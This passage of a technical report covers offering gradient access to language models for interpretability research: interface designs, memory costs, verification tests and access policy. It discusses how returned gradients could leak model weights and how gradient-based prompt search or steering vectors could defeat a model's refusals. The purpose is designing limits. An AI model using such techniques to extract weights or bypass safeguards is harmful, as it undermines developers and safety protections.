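| Attribution patching | Heads, neurons, layer outputs or edge inputs | Logit difference | Weighted cross-entropy |
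| Attribution patching on the task about years | The same | Probability difference over 100 tokens | Custom log-probability loss |
| EAP-IG | Component inputs, at blended prompts | Logit difference | Weighted cross-entropy |
| EAP-IG with KL divergence | Component inputs, at blended prompts | KL divergence from the clean output | Logit access |
| RelP and GIM | Internal components | Logit difference | Weighted cross-entropy |
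| Hessian-vector correction | Internal components | Logit difference, differentiated twice | None exactly; weighted cross-entropy at two nearby activations gives an approximation |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature attribution | Residual stream | Logit difference | Weighted cross-entropy |
| Scores between features in different layers | Residual stream at the earlier layer | Strength of the later feature | Cotangent input |
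| Steering vector trained on target text | The added vector | Log-probability of the response | Weighted cross-entropy |
| Steering vector trained with BiPO or RePS | The added vector | Function of two responses' log-probabilities | Custom log-probability loss |
| Steering vector trained on rewards | The added vector | Reward-weighted log-probabilities | Weighted cross-entropy |
| Steering vector trained without a target | The added vector | Change in later activations | Cotangent input |
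| Soft prompt | Input vectors | Log-probability of target text | Weighted cross-entropy |
| Prompt search with EPO | Token embeddings | Neuron or feature activation, minus a fluency penalty | Cotangent input |

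## Serving gradients while the weights stay private

Cotangent input would support nearly every method described so far, but a specification still has to settle where the researcher's own calculations run. That choice affects how much data crosses the network, how long the server has to remember a forward pass, and how much a user can learn about the weights. A developer can choose among three designs:

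- **Raw gradients:** the server returns whole gradient tensors, and the researcher computes everything else locally.
- **Cotangent exchange:** the researcher computes the objective locally and sends a cotangent. The server carries it back through the model and returns the gradient, or a score computed from it.
- **Submitted code:** the researcher sends a small program that runs beside the model, and only its results come back.

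### The size of raw gradients

Raw gradients are the easiest to specify, but they can take up a lot of bandwidth. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, 64 attention heads per layer and a residual stream 8,192 entries wide. For a 1,024-token prompt, the stream's gradients at one site per layer take up

80 × 1,024 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 GB

One 4-byte score per head and position takes up

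80 × 64 × 1,024 × 4 bytes ≈ 21 MB

The saving is larger than the difference between these two figures, because a researcher who computes the head scores locally needs each head's output on the clean and corrupted runs as well as the gradients. Each head's output has 128 numbers before the layer's output matrix, so 64 heads again give 8,192 numbers per position, and the three tensors total about 4 GB.

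Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, compared two remote systems over a connection of about 60 MB per second. At that speed, the three tensors take 67 seconds to transfer and the scores take a third of a second. For 1,000 prompts, the tensors take 19 hours and the scores take 6 minutes.

Some raw gradients are small, though. The summed gradient for a steering vector is 33 kilobytes. The stream's gradient at a single layer, which is enough to score every feature of a sparse autoencoder there, is 17 megabytes. Each request should therefore specify which sites to return gradients for, so that nobody has to download gradients for 80 layers to study one.

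### Cotangent exchange in Petals

Petals, the system that spreads a model across many people's computers, trains soft prompts by exchanging cotangents. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Petals*. Each server holds some of the layers, and one training update works as follows:

1. The researcher's machine looks up the embeddings of the text, places the soft prompt in front and sends the vectors to the servers.
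2. The servers run their layers in turn, and the final hidden states come back.
3. The researcher's machine computes the logits, the loss and the cotangent at the final hidden states.
4. The cotangent goes through the servers in reverse order, and each one carries it back through its own layers.
5. The gradient at the input comes back, and the researcher's machine updates the prompt.

The servers' weights never change, so many people can train different prompts on the same servers.

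The backward pass needs activations from the forward pass, so some machine has to store either those activations or the inputs needed to recompute them. In Petals, the researcher's machine stores the vectors that entered each server and sends them again with the cotangent. The server then reruns its layers before running the backward pass. A server could instead keep its activations in GPU memory between the two passes, but a researcher who took a minute to compute a loss would then tie up gigabytes of that memory for the whole minute.

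This statelessness increases bandwidth use. If one server holds all the layers and the input is 1,024 vectors of 8,192 numbers, each update takes five transfers of about 17 MB at 16-bit precision: the input, the final hidden states, the input again, the cotangent and the gradient. The 30,000 updates that Lester and colleagues used for each soft prompt would transfer about 2.5 terabytes, even with one example per update. Petals compresses these vectors, which reduces the total, but it still grows in proportion to the number of updates.

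A developer that keeps its weights private couldn't adopt Petals unchanged, because the researcher's machine needs the embedding and unembedding matrices. The developer would have to keep both on the server, accept token indices and soft-prompt vectors as inputs, and accept cotangents at the logits.

### Submitted code in NNsight and NDIF

NNsight is an open-source extension of PyTorch, the software library that most researchers use to build and run models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs NNsight programs on models that many researchers share. According to NDIF's *NNsight* page, the models include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and researchers can register for a free key.

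The researcher writes PyTorch code that refers to activations inside the model as if they were already available. In the design Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NNsight turns this code into an intervention graph, a list of operations with two kinds of link to the model. Getters copy a value out of the model into the researcher's operations, and setters put a result back. The server joins the graph to the model's own computation, runs them together, and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

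For gradients, the main advantage of submitted code is that the objective arrives with the request. The server can compute it as soon as the forward pass ends and start the backward pass immediately, without waiting for a cotangent or running the model forward twice. Submitted code can also change gradients during the backward pass, which could let GIM's softer softmax run in one request instead of about one per layer.

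NNsight can also send a whole training loop as one request, called a session. In one example from the paper, a session trains a small LoRA adapter on the last MLP layer of Llama 3.1 70B in ten updates. The adapter and optimizer stay on the server until the loop ends. For a steering run with thousands of updates, such as BiPO's, a session would remove the network delay between updates.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested the design on activation patching with a batch of 32 prompts. NDIF added a roughly constant communication delay across model sizes compared with loading the model on a dedicated machine. It was still faster overall for models of about 3 billion parameters or more, because the model was already loaded. NDIF was about as fast as Petals for ordinary forward passes but much faster for patching, because Petals has to send hidden states to the researcher's machine and back for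 each intervention. These tests didn't time a backward pass, but the same argument about data transfer applies.

Researchers still have to decide which results to download. The paper's example of attribution patching saves and downloads the activations and gradients at every token, then selects the positions of interest. If the researcher wants only one position in a 1,024-token prompt, selecting it in the submitted code would make the download about a thousand times smaller.

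Running other people's code creates a security problem. Anthropic's Garçon, an internal system from 2021 for inspecting and modifying models on a remote cluster, accepts arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF instead blocks direct access to the parameters and allows only operations on an approved list, so users can safely share one copy.

The developer of a closed model would need a stricter list than NDIF's, because NDIF serves models whose weights are already public. For example, NNsight lets users apply a model's final layers to an activation from a middle layer to see which token the model would predict at that point. This is harmless with Llama, but on a closed model, a user who could feed chosen vectors into a single layer and read the output would learn about that layer's weights without reading the parameters directly.

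A cotangent exchange also hides the experiment's objective from the developer, who receives only arrays of numbers. Submitted code shows the developer what the researcher is testing, which an auditor may not want. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes neutral hosts that have no stake in either side's business. This would help with confidentiality, but the developer would have to trust another organization with the weights.

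### Does NDIF return gradients remotely?

Published sources disagree about whether NNsight supports gradients in remote execution. Smithery's *nnsight remote interpretability*, a third-party guide, states that it doesn't, but the official material indicates that it does. The attribution-patching code in the paper requests gradients with the remote option switched on, and the adapter example runs its backward passes on NDIF. The project page by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also lists gradients among the values users can access, along with a switch between local and remote execution.

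Smithery's guide may be out of date. Its example reads the gradient after the backward pass, while NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* requires users to save gradients inside a special block that surrounds the backward pass. But the current official documentation could be clearer. The README for NNsight 0.8.4 (November 2026) has a local example that reads a gradient and a remote example that reads only a hidden state. Since the README also states that the same code runs in both places, NDIF probably supports remote gradients, but a researcher should send a small test request before planning a study around them.

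### Training services keep their gradients

Services that train adapters routinely run backward passes without returning gradients to the user. On Tinker, Thinking Machines' service, one call runs the model forward and backward and adds the resulting gradient to a stored gradient for the adapter. A second call updates the adapter with Adam.

Tinker's documentation is inconsistent about what the first call returns. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* and *tinker.types* both briefly describe the output as including gradients. But the detailed field list in Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.ForwardBackwardOutput* contains only the type of the loss outputs, the loss outputs themselves, and training metrics, none of which is a gradient. The loss outputs are named tensors for each example, such as the model's log-probability for each token. So a Tinker user shouldn't expect to receive any gradient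 tensor, even with a custom loss.

Users may still learn something about the gradient if they can compare the adapter's weights before and after an update. But Adam divides each gradient entry by a running measure of its size, so its first update moves nearly every weight by the same amount. Gradient entries of 3 and 0.03 move their weights equally far, so the comparison reveals the signs of the entries but not their sizes, which attribution depends on.

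Turning such a service into a gradient interface would probably not be hard, since the server already computes activation gradients when it computes the adapter's gradients. The developer would have to keep the activation gradients, name the sites in the model they correspond to, and decide what to return.

### What a backward pass takes

Memory is often a bigger obstacle than computing time. During the forward pass, PyTorch records each operation and, as Red Hat (2026) explains, saves the intermediate values that the backward pass will need. A server that only generates text can discard nearly all of these values as it runs.

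In the 70-billion-parameter example, the inputs to the 80 layers take up 1.3 GB for a 1,024-token prompt. The attention weights take up another 10.7 GB if the server stores them in full, because each of the 64 heads in each layer has a 1,024-by-1,024 table. At 8,192 tokens, the layer inputs grow to 10.7 GB and the attention weights to 687 GB. Fast attention code avoids storing these tables by recomputing them in pieces, but the query-key correction in AtP* can't use it.

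A service that computes gradients only for activations can store less than a training run. For a linear layer y = Wx, the gradient at x is Wᵀ times the cotangent at y, so the service can compute it without storing x. Only the weight gradient needs x, and a service with fixed weights never computes weight gradients. It still has to store the values that nonlinear operations need for their gradients.

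A server can save more memory with gradient checkpointing, the usual technique for recomputing values instead of storing them. DiffSynth-Studio's *diffsynth.core.gradient*, documentation for an image and video toolkit, describes the method. The server stores only the input to each block of the model and reruns the block when the backward pass reaches it. This adds roughly one forward pass, which raises total computation by about half if a forward pass and an activation-only backward pass take equal computation.

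A researcher can use one forward pass for several objectives on the same prompt. In NDIF's guide, an example with two objectives has the first backward pass keep the stored values for the second. Ten objectives then take about 11 units of computation instead of 20. The interface should therefore accept several cotangents per request, as long as the server has enough memory to keep the values.

**Inference engines.** Developers usually deploy models with software built only to generate text quickly, such as vLLM or TensorRT-LLM. These engines don't save what a backward pass needs, and many of their fastest routines have no backward version. NNsight can wrap vLLM, but according to Smithery's guide, it doesn't provide gradients there. To serve gradients, a developer would probably run a separate copy of the model in a training framework. That takes more hardware, and the copy may differ slightly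 from the model customers use.

**Quantized weights.** Many deployed models store each weight in 8 or 4 bits to save memory. The server can still compute activation gradients by converting the weights back to a higher precision as it multiplies by them. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni et al., 2023) trained adapters through frozen 4-bit models this way. Rounding the activations is more of a problem because it makes the exact slope zero almost everywhere. For example, if the server rounds to the nearest 0.1, both 0.41 and 0.43 become 0.4. Developers usually ignore the rounding in the backward pass, which gives a useful gradient of a slightly different function.

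**Sharded models.** The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so developers split them across several. Take the two neurons from the previous section, which contributed (3, 6) and (2, −1) to the gradient at their shared input. If each neuron is on a different GPU, neither GPU has the full gradient until the service adds the two parts to get (5, 5). PyTorch includes tools for running a backward pass across machines, but the machines still have to communicate. When submitted code touches an activation that is split across GPUs, NDIF gathers the pieces into a full tensor, runs the code and splits the result again. If a request touches every layer, NDIF repeats this at every layer.

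### What gradients reveal about the weights

The backward pass multiplies by the model's weights, so any gradient it returns contains some information about them. This information is easy to read at the final hidden state, where the gradient of a logit difference is the difference between two rows of the unembedding matrix. Weighted cross-entropy gives the same result. With enough of these differences, a user would know the whole matrix except for one vector added to every row, which has no effect on the model's probabilities. In Llama 3.1 70B, this matrix holds about 1.05 billion numbers, or 1.5% of the weights.

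Gradients at earlier sites give less direct information, but there is no layer at which they suddenly stop being informative. One layer earlier, the gradient is the difference between two rows plus that layer's correction. Earlier still, the corrections from more layers mix together.

The shape of the returned data can also reveal details of the architecture that many closed developers don't publish. A raw gradient shows how wide the residual stream is, and a full set of head scores shows how many layers and heads the model has.

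The best-known theoretical result comes from *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), which studies services that explain a prediction by returning the gradient of the output with respect to the input. A linear model f(x) = w · x shows the risk, because its gradient is w and one request therefore reveals every weight. Someone who sees only predictions gets one number per request and needs as many requests as there are weights.

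Milli and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The number of gradient requests needed to learn such a network grows only slightly faster than its number of neurons. It does not depend on the size of the input, because a larger input gives a longer gradient and each request therefore returns more information. In experiments, imitating a model from its gradients took orders of magnitude fewer requests than imitating it from its predictions.

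Later work extended the attack to deeper image classifiers. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) used gradient explanations to train imitations without the original training data. The imitations reached 97% of the original model's accuracy on one standard dataset and 98% on another, but needed 2 million and 20 million requests respectively.

It isn't clear how much of this carries over to language models. The theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer and attackers who can choose any input, while a language model has dozens of layers, and a text-only interface accepts only tokens. None of these results shows that someone could rebuild a large language model from its gradients.

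Interfaces that don't serve gradients can also leak information about the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used only ordinary features of OpenAI's interface, including log-probabilities, to recover the unembedding matrices of two small models for less than $20 each, up to an unknown change of coordinates. Gradients at the final hidden state would remove that uncertainty because they are in the model's own coordinates. A developer should therefore compare what a gradient interface would leak with what its existing interface already leaks. The extra leak may be modest if the service doesn't offer gradients at the last few sites.

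### Limiting the leak

Returning one score per head instead of the raw gradient removes most of the information in each response. This works best when the server computes the other vector in the dot product, as in attribution patching between two prompts. If researchers can supply any vector, each score measures the raw gradient along one direction, and enough scores would reconstruct it. Returning only scores also limits research. Sparse-autoencoder attribution needs either the raw gradient or a way to upload the decoder, and steering vectors can't be trained on scores alone.

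**Site limits.** A developer can withhold raw gradients at the final hidden state and the layers just before it, and return only scores there. This would limit most methods in this report very little, because steering usually works best in middle layers and attribution patching needs only scores. Raw gradients are harder to withhold at the input embeddings, because soft prompts need them there. The developer can still protect the embedding matrix by returning only shortlists for prompt search, as the section on prompts explains.

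**Query and download limits.** Bau argues that a provider can make theft of a very large model easy to detect by limiting how much data leaves the server. If the limit is low enough, copying the weights would take all users' combined bandwidth for many months or years. Such a limit is feasible because researchers can do most of their work on the server and download only results.

Some arithmetic shows how well this fits each design. Suppose all users together can download 1 GB a day from the 70-billion-parameter model:

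| Download | Size | At 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights at 16-bit precision | 141 GB | 141 days |
| The unembedding matrix | 2.1 GB | About 2 days |
| Stream gradients for one prompt, all layers | 1.3 GB | Less than one prompt a day |
| Head scores for one prompt | 21 MB | 47 prompts a day |
| Summed gradient for a steering vector | 33 KB | About 30,000 updates a day |

A download limit strict enough to protect the weights therefore rules out returning raw gradients at every layer, but still easily allows training steering vectors. It does little to protect the unembedding matrix, which is small enough to download in two days. Download limits need to be combined with site limits, because volume alone is a poor measure of how much a response reveals.

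A developer can vet users and forbid extraction by contract. The technical limits can then be much looser, because identified users with reputations have more to lose. But a developer who chooses the users can also exclude its critics, so it would be better for an independent body to judge applications.

**On-site work.** Researchers can also work on the developer's own network, where they can use raw gradients at any point in the model because only their conclusions leave it. This is the most complete access short of handing over the weights. It also takes the most staff time, suits only a few people, and makes experiments harder for others to repeat.

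### Wide access or narrow access?

One reason for wide access is that nobody knows in advance which questions will matter. Bau argues that testing for anticipated problems isn't enough, and that a large community with access to model internals would be better prepared for unexpected ones. With an interface, the developer can also quickly close access or change the rules, whereas it can't withdraw an open model once people have copied it.

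Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues add evidence that researchers need hosting as well as permission. They looked at 184 papers on the internals of open models. Even after more capable open models came out, 60.6% of the papers since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. In 2024, the median released model was about ten times as large as the median model in the research papers. These figures are old, but the gap arose among models anyone could download, so secrecy can't have caused it. A free gradient service for large open models would help narrow this gap without putting any secrets at risk.

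Misuse is a reason to restrict gradient access, as is theft. Gradients at the embeddings make it easier to search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and someone can copy such a prompt into the public product. Steering vectors and soft prompts, by contrast, work only where users can insert vectors, but the gradient service lets them do so. BiPO vectors overcame most of Llama-2-7b-chat's refusals, and a service that lets users steer a far more capable model and read its answers could be dangerous in itself.

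These risks vary so much between methods that a single rule for all gradients makes little sense. Scores for heads and layers on ordinary prompts reveal little about the weights and don't directly help anyone misuse the model, so a developer could reasonably offer them to many researchers. Prompt search and trained steering on a frontier model should be limited to vetted users, and perhaps to on-site work. Raw gradients in the middle layers pose an intermediate risk, and download limits seem a sensible way to control it.

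### What closed laboratories offer outsiders

The working systems described here don't provide gradients from closed laboratories' models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that NDIF gives no access to proprietary models such as GPT-4 or Claude, though they consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt the same design. Public interfaces to these models don't return gradients, so outsiders could get them only through private arrangements.

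In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

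None of these terms mentions gradients. Employee-like access could include them, since Anthropic has had internal tools for inspecting its models since at least 2021, but METR's staff may not have permission to use such tools or may not need them. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so gradients would be an obvious request for it to make to OpenAI, but it is unclear from the terms whether its agreed scope includes them.

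Apollo Research's list of requests leaves out gradients, and the European Union's Code of Practice mentions them but doesn't require any particular way to serve them.

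## Checking that the returned gradients are right

A researcher can test a gradient interface without seeing the weights or the code. A gradient predicts how the objective will respond to small changes, and forward passes can measure that response. The service only has to let the researcher add a vector to an activation, and to return the objective with enough digits to measure the change.

### Finite differences

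The most informative test is to move an activation slightly in both directions and compare the result with the gradient. Let a be the activation, g the returned gradient, d a direction of length 1 and ε the step size. Then

(L(a + εd) − L(a − εd)) / 2ε ≈ d · g

In the toy output layer, the log-probability of A has a gradient of 0.425 with respect to the first entry of h. Suppose the service rounds log-probabilities to four decimal places:

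| Step ε | L after adding ε | L after subtracting ε | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1429 | −1.0986 | 0.478 |
| 0.1 | −0.3672 | −0.4523 | 0.426 |
| 0.01 | −0.4034 | −0.4119 | 0.425 |
| 0.001 | −0.4072 | −0.4080 | 0.400 |
| 0.0001 | −0.4076 | −0.4076 | 0 |

The largest step fails because the objective curves, and the smallest ones fail because of rounding. The researcher should therefore try several step sizes and look for a range where the estimate barely changes. In bfloat16, adding 0.001 to an activation of 1 has no effect, because the next number the format can represent is about 1.008. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) reports the same pattern for finite differences in GPT-2 Large at this precision, and recommends choosing the step size on the exact model being studied.

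Testing along the returned gradient's direction gives a strong signal but can hide missing entries. If the true gradient is (3, 4) and the service returns (3, 0), a step along (1, 0) changes the objective at a rate of 3, as predicted. Along (0.6, 0.8), the true rate is 5 but the predicted rate is 1.8, which exposes the error. The test should therefore include random directions, although their slopes are harder to measure because they are usually small. In a stream 8,192 entries wide, the slope along a typical random direction is about 90 times smaller than the gradient's length.

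The pattern of failures helps locate the fault:

- If the measured slope is five times the predicted one at every site, the service has probably averaged over five tokens or prompts. The researcher should compute L from the returned log-probabilities, because a service that averages both the loss and its gradient will agree with itself.
- If only the sign is wrong, the service has probably returned the gradient of the loss instead of the log-probability.
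- If late sites pass and early ones fail, something between them may be blocking part of the gradient.

A blocked gradient cannot be detected from the model's output. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, deliberately stopped gradients through part of three MLP layers in Gemma-4-12B. The output stayed the same, but the gradient in the lowest layers had a cosine similarity of only 0.01 to 0.35 with the ordinary gradient. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Finite differences revealed the change. On one prompt, the loss fell about three to four times as fast as the length of the altered gradient predicted.

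Faults of this kind also occur by accident. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) lists wrong gradients among the bugs that cause no crash, and suggests numerical checks to find them. Splitting a model across GPUs creates more opportunities for error. *TTrace* (2025), a tool for checking distributed training, detected 11 known silent bugs and three new ones in two widely used Nvidia libraries. The bugs included wrongly scaled tensors and communication between the wrong groups of GPUs.

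### Quicker consistency tests

**Doubling the cotangent** should double every entry of the gradient, because a backward pass is linear in the vector that starts it. On a fixed-loss interface, the researcher doubles the target weights instead. If the gradient grows by less, the service may be clipping it. For example, clipping to length 1 turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8). This test can't detect a constant error in scale, since a gradient that is five times too small still doubles.

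**Later positions should have zero gradient.** In a causal model, each position depends only on itself and earlier ones. The model predicts the sixth token from the fifth position, so the gradient of that token's log-probability must be exactly zero from the sixth position onwards. A nonzero value at the sixth position suggests that the service has shifted the target by one. Nonzero values further on suggest that the objective includes extra tokens or that the attention mask isn't working. However, nonzero values can be correct in models that let tokens within an image attend to one another in both directions.

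A prompt's gradient shouldn't depend on which other prompts the server processes with it. Researchers can test this by changing the rest of the batch. If adding a second prompt halves the gradient, the service is averaging over the batch. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026), a set of automatic checks for PyTorch models, replaces one item in a batch and checks whether the outputs for the others change. This exposed an image classifier whose predictions depended on the other images in the batch. The checks also found Hugging Face models that ignored their attention masks.

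By completeness, the sum of the integrated gradients scores at one site should approach the measured effect of patching that whole site as the number of steps increases. A gap that settles at a constant proportion of the effect suggests a scaling error. A gap that varies between prompts but doesn't shrink with more steps may come from a discontinuity in the model.

**Repeating an identical call** shows the noise level for every other test. Lee's repeated 32-bit gradients were identical, and repeated bfloat16 gradients had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9989. Small differences are normal because floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. *StreamBP* (2025), a memory-saving method that reorders the backward pass, changed bfloat16 gradients by at most 0.04%. A much larger difference suggests the model or its settings have changed.

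An all-zero gradient may mean that the site is not connected to the objective, or that the objective is constant, like the sum of all output probabilities, which is always 1. Gwardys avoids constant objectives by giving the outputs random weights, and treats a missing gradient as a failure but a zero gradient as a warning. A gradient service should likewise return an error, not zeros, for a disconnected site.

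### Low precision

Rounding within the backward pass usually causes only small errors. *miniTE* (2026), a study of low-precision reinforcement learning, compared backward passes with 32-bit references. The largest relative error was 0.17% in bfloat16 and 3.8% in MXFP8, an 8-bit format.

Rounding in the forward pass can be far more damaging. Lee compared bfloat16 and 32-bit gradients on prompts of 2,400 to 3,600 tokens, most of them from CT images. The median cosine similarity was at least 0.98 in the upper half of Gemma-4-12B but about 0.02 in the lowest third. Long text prompts had the same problem, while short ones had a median of about 0.7. Gemma-4-31B also had the problem with 4-bit weights, but Qwen3.8-27B was much less affected.

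When Lee ran a 32-bit backward pass on activations from the bfloat16 forward pass, it reproduced the bfloat16 gradient almost exactly, so the backward arithmetic wasn't responsible. The bfloat16 gradient was off because the true gradient changed very quickly with the activations. Adding 0.01% random noise to every layer's output pushed the cosine similarity below 0.9 in 7 of 10 measurements, and bfloat16 changed those outputs by about 1%.

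In this case, a bfloat16 service would have passed the repeated-call test while returning gradients that were useless in the early layers, so repeatability isn't enough. A finite-difference test on a short prompt at a late layer would probably have missed the problem too. Researchers should include long prompts and early layers in their tests, and request some gradients at 32-bit precision for comparison.

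Even the 32-bit gradient predicted changes in loss accurately only over a tiny distance. Lee moved the adapter weights a distance of 0.0001 against the gradient, and on three of five prompts the loss fell by at most 18% of the predicted amount. At 0.000001, the changes in loss were too small to measure reliably. When no step size gives a stable answer, the researcher can't tell whether the backward code is correct, but does know not to use the gradient for large interventions.

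### Correct gradients from the wrong model

Finite differences can't detect a fault that affects the forward and backward passes equally, because the service then returns a correct gradient for a prompt or model the researcher didn't ask about.

The service may add hidden text, such as a system prompt, to the researcher's input. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for detecting substituted models, notes that honest providers choose default system prompts and inference software, usually without documenting them. If the returned gradient has more positions than the researcher's input has tokens, the service has added something. The service should return the exact token indices it processed so that researchers can rule out hidden text.

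Quantized weights cause a similar problem, because the gradient may be correct for the 4-bit copy but not for the model that customers use. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that log-probabilities reliably reveal quantization and minor version changes when the auditor has a reference copy. For a private model, the best available reference may be the developer's public product, if it returns log-probabilities.

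The model may also change during a study. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, despite noise in the returned values. A researcher can apply this method by recording log-probabilities for a fixed set of prompts before and after each experiment.

### Experts that switch

Many large models have mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router scores a set of small networks, called experts, and selects only the highest-scoring few for each token. A tiny change in these scores can swap one expert for another and make the output jump.

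A backward pass treats the current selection of experts as fixed. *Router Drift Control* (2026) shows that the router scores of unselected experts get a gradient of zero, even if one of them is close to being selected. A finite-difference estimate will therefore differ from a correct gradient if the step changes which experts are selected.

Suppose a router picks two experts from scores of 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00. According to a bound in *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026), the selection can't change if every score moves by less than half the gap between the lowest chosen score and the highest score left out. Here the gap is 0.01, so the selection stays the same if every score moves by less than 0.005. A researcher who can see the router scores can choose a small enough step, but it is easier if the service can hold the selection fixed.

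Routers can also switch experts without any deliberate change. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) found that about 10% of routers chose different experts in training software than in inference software. A gradient service that runs a separate copy of the model in a training framework could have the same mismatch with the public product.

Expert switches also break completeness. If the objective rises smoothly by 1 and jumps by 2 at a switch, the total change is 3, but integrated gradients add up to 1. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) found a large gap between these two quantities when a mixture-of-experts model reselected its experts at each step, and fixing the selection substantially reduced it.

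*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for interventions. The researchers replaced experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and predicted the effect on a logit difference from first and second derivatives at five points. The average error was 0.0553, but it fell to 0.00025 when they fixed the expert selections in later layers, even though the effects kept 91% of their average size. Using 20 points instead of five made almost no difference. A correction that estimates the effect of changes in expert selection reduced the error by about 60%, but it currently takes more computation than running the interventions directly.

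### Correct gradients that estimate patching poorly

A gradient-based estimate can disagree with exact patching even when the interface returns the correct gradient. In the earlier example, where L = a² and the full patch changes L by −8, moving 1% of the way in each direction gives a slope of −12 per full patch. This matches the gradient-based estimate, so the gradient is correct even though the estimate is wrong about the full patch's effect.

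To tell a poor estimate from a wrong gradient, a researcher can apply 1%, 10% and 100% of a patch and compare each measured effect with the gradient-based estimate. If they agree at 1% but not at 100%, the estimate needs correcting. If they disagree at every small step, and rounding and expert switches can't explain it, the interface is probably returning wrong gradients.

It is hard to predict from a component alone whether its estimate will fail. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from nonlinear responses in later layers. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their reliability score, which uses second derivatives, can flag suspect components, but running a sample of exact patches checks the estimates more directly.

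The answer can vary greatly between models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, the October 2026 study of robot-control models, attribution patching failed on π0.5 but worked well on the other model:

| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 (p = 0.490) | 0.097 (p = 0.448) |

The gradient estimates for GR00T N1.7 would give a researcher nearly the right ranking. π0.5's worst errors came from prompts that reversed a direction, such as "left" for "right", and were most severe at four layers. Leaving out these prompts raised the rank correlation to 0.251, but the Pearson correlation to only 0.097.

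The study attributes the errors to nonlinear effects, which is plausible because the errors were largest in early layers. But each model ran at its default precision, and the correlations alone can't rule out a numerical problem. Testing small steps along the same patches would help show which explanation is right. The two models also differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast between them to how they process language.

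### Correcting estimates with Guided-AP

If the gradients pass but the estimates are poor, a researcher can use Guided-AP, Zhang and colleagues' median correction, which is described in the section on attribution patching. For example, if three sampled neurons have true effects 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 above their estimates, Guided-AP adds the median, 0.04, to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. The sample uses 64 of the 256 exact patches per layer.

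Whether Guided-AP saves time over exact patching depends on the task. On Gemma-2-9B, with prompts about who received an object, Guided-AP brought the average error below 1% in 2.1 seconds per layer, compared with 16.4 seconds for exact patching from the top of the ranking. On subject-verb agreement, exact patching was faster, taking 0.4 seconds compared with 1.3. On factual prompts, Guided-AP did not bring the average error below 1%.

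Another version learns each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements for each combination of model and task, then corrected average effects over 100 new prompts without patching any of them. The correction reduced the error by 75–79% on factual prompts. On prompts about who received an object, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's error by 52%, probably because heads with large estimates were overrepresented in the measurements. They project that the initial measurements save more work than they require only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

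Exact patches need high precision as well. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the same estimates with 64-bit arithmetic at the output, Guided-AP's single-prompt improvement on Gemma fell from 17–26% to 10–23%. Researchers should also run the finite-difference tests before applying Guided-AP, because it corrects errors whatever their cause and could hide a faulty gradient.

### Acceptance checklist

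The tolerances here are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

| What to run | What to accept |
|---|---|
| The same call five times | Cosine similarity above 0.99 |
| Finite differences along the gradient and several random directions, at early and late sites, on short and long prompts | Agreement within a few percent at two neighbouring step sizes |
| A doubled cotangent | A doubled gradient, apart from noise |
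| An objective at one token | Exactly zero at later positions |
| The same prompt in a different batch | No change beyond noise |
| Integrated gradients with more and more steps, with expert selection fixed | A gap that shrinks towards zero |
| The same gradient at 32 bits | Cosine similarity above 0.95 |
| Log-probabilities on fixed prompts, before and after the study | No change beyond noise |
| Exact patches on top-ranked and randomly chosen components | A ranking close to the gradient's; otherwise, correct the estimates before using them |

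Each response should carry:

- an exact model version that changes whenever the weights do
- the precision of the weights, activations and backward pass
- all token indices, including any the service added
- the site's name, position and place relative to normalization
- the objective's value, its sign, and whether the service summed or averaged it
- any stop-gradients, clipping or other changes to the backward pass
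- the selected experts, and whether the service held them fixed
- the software version and attention method
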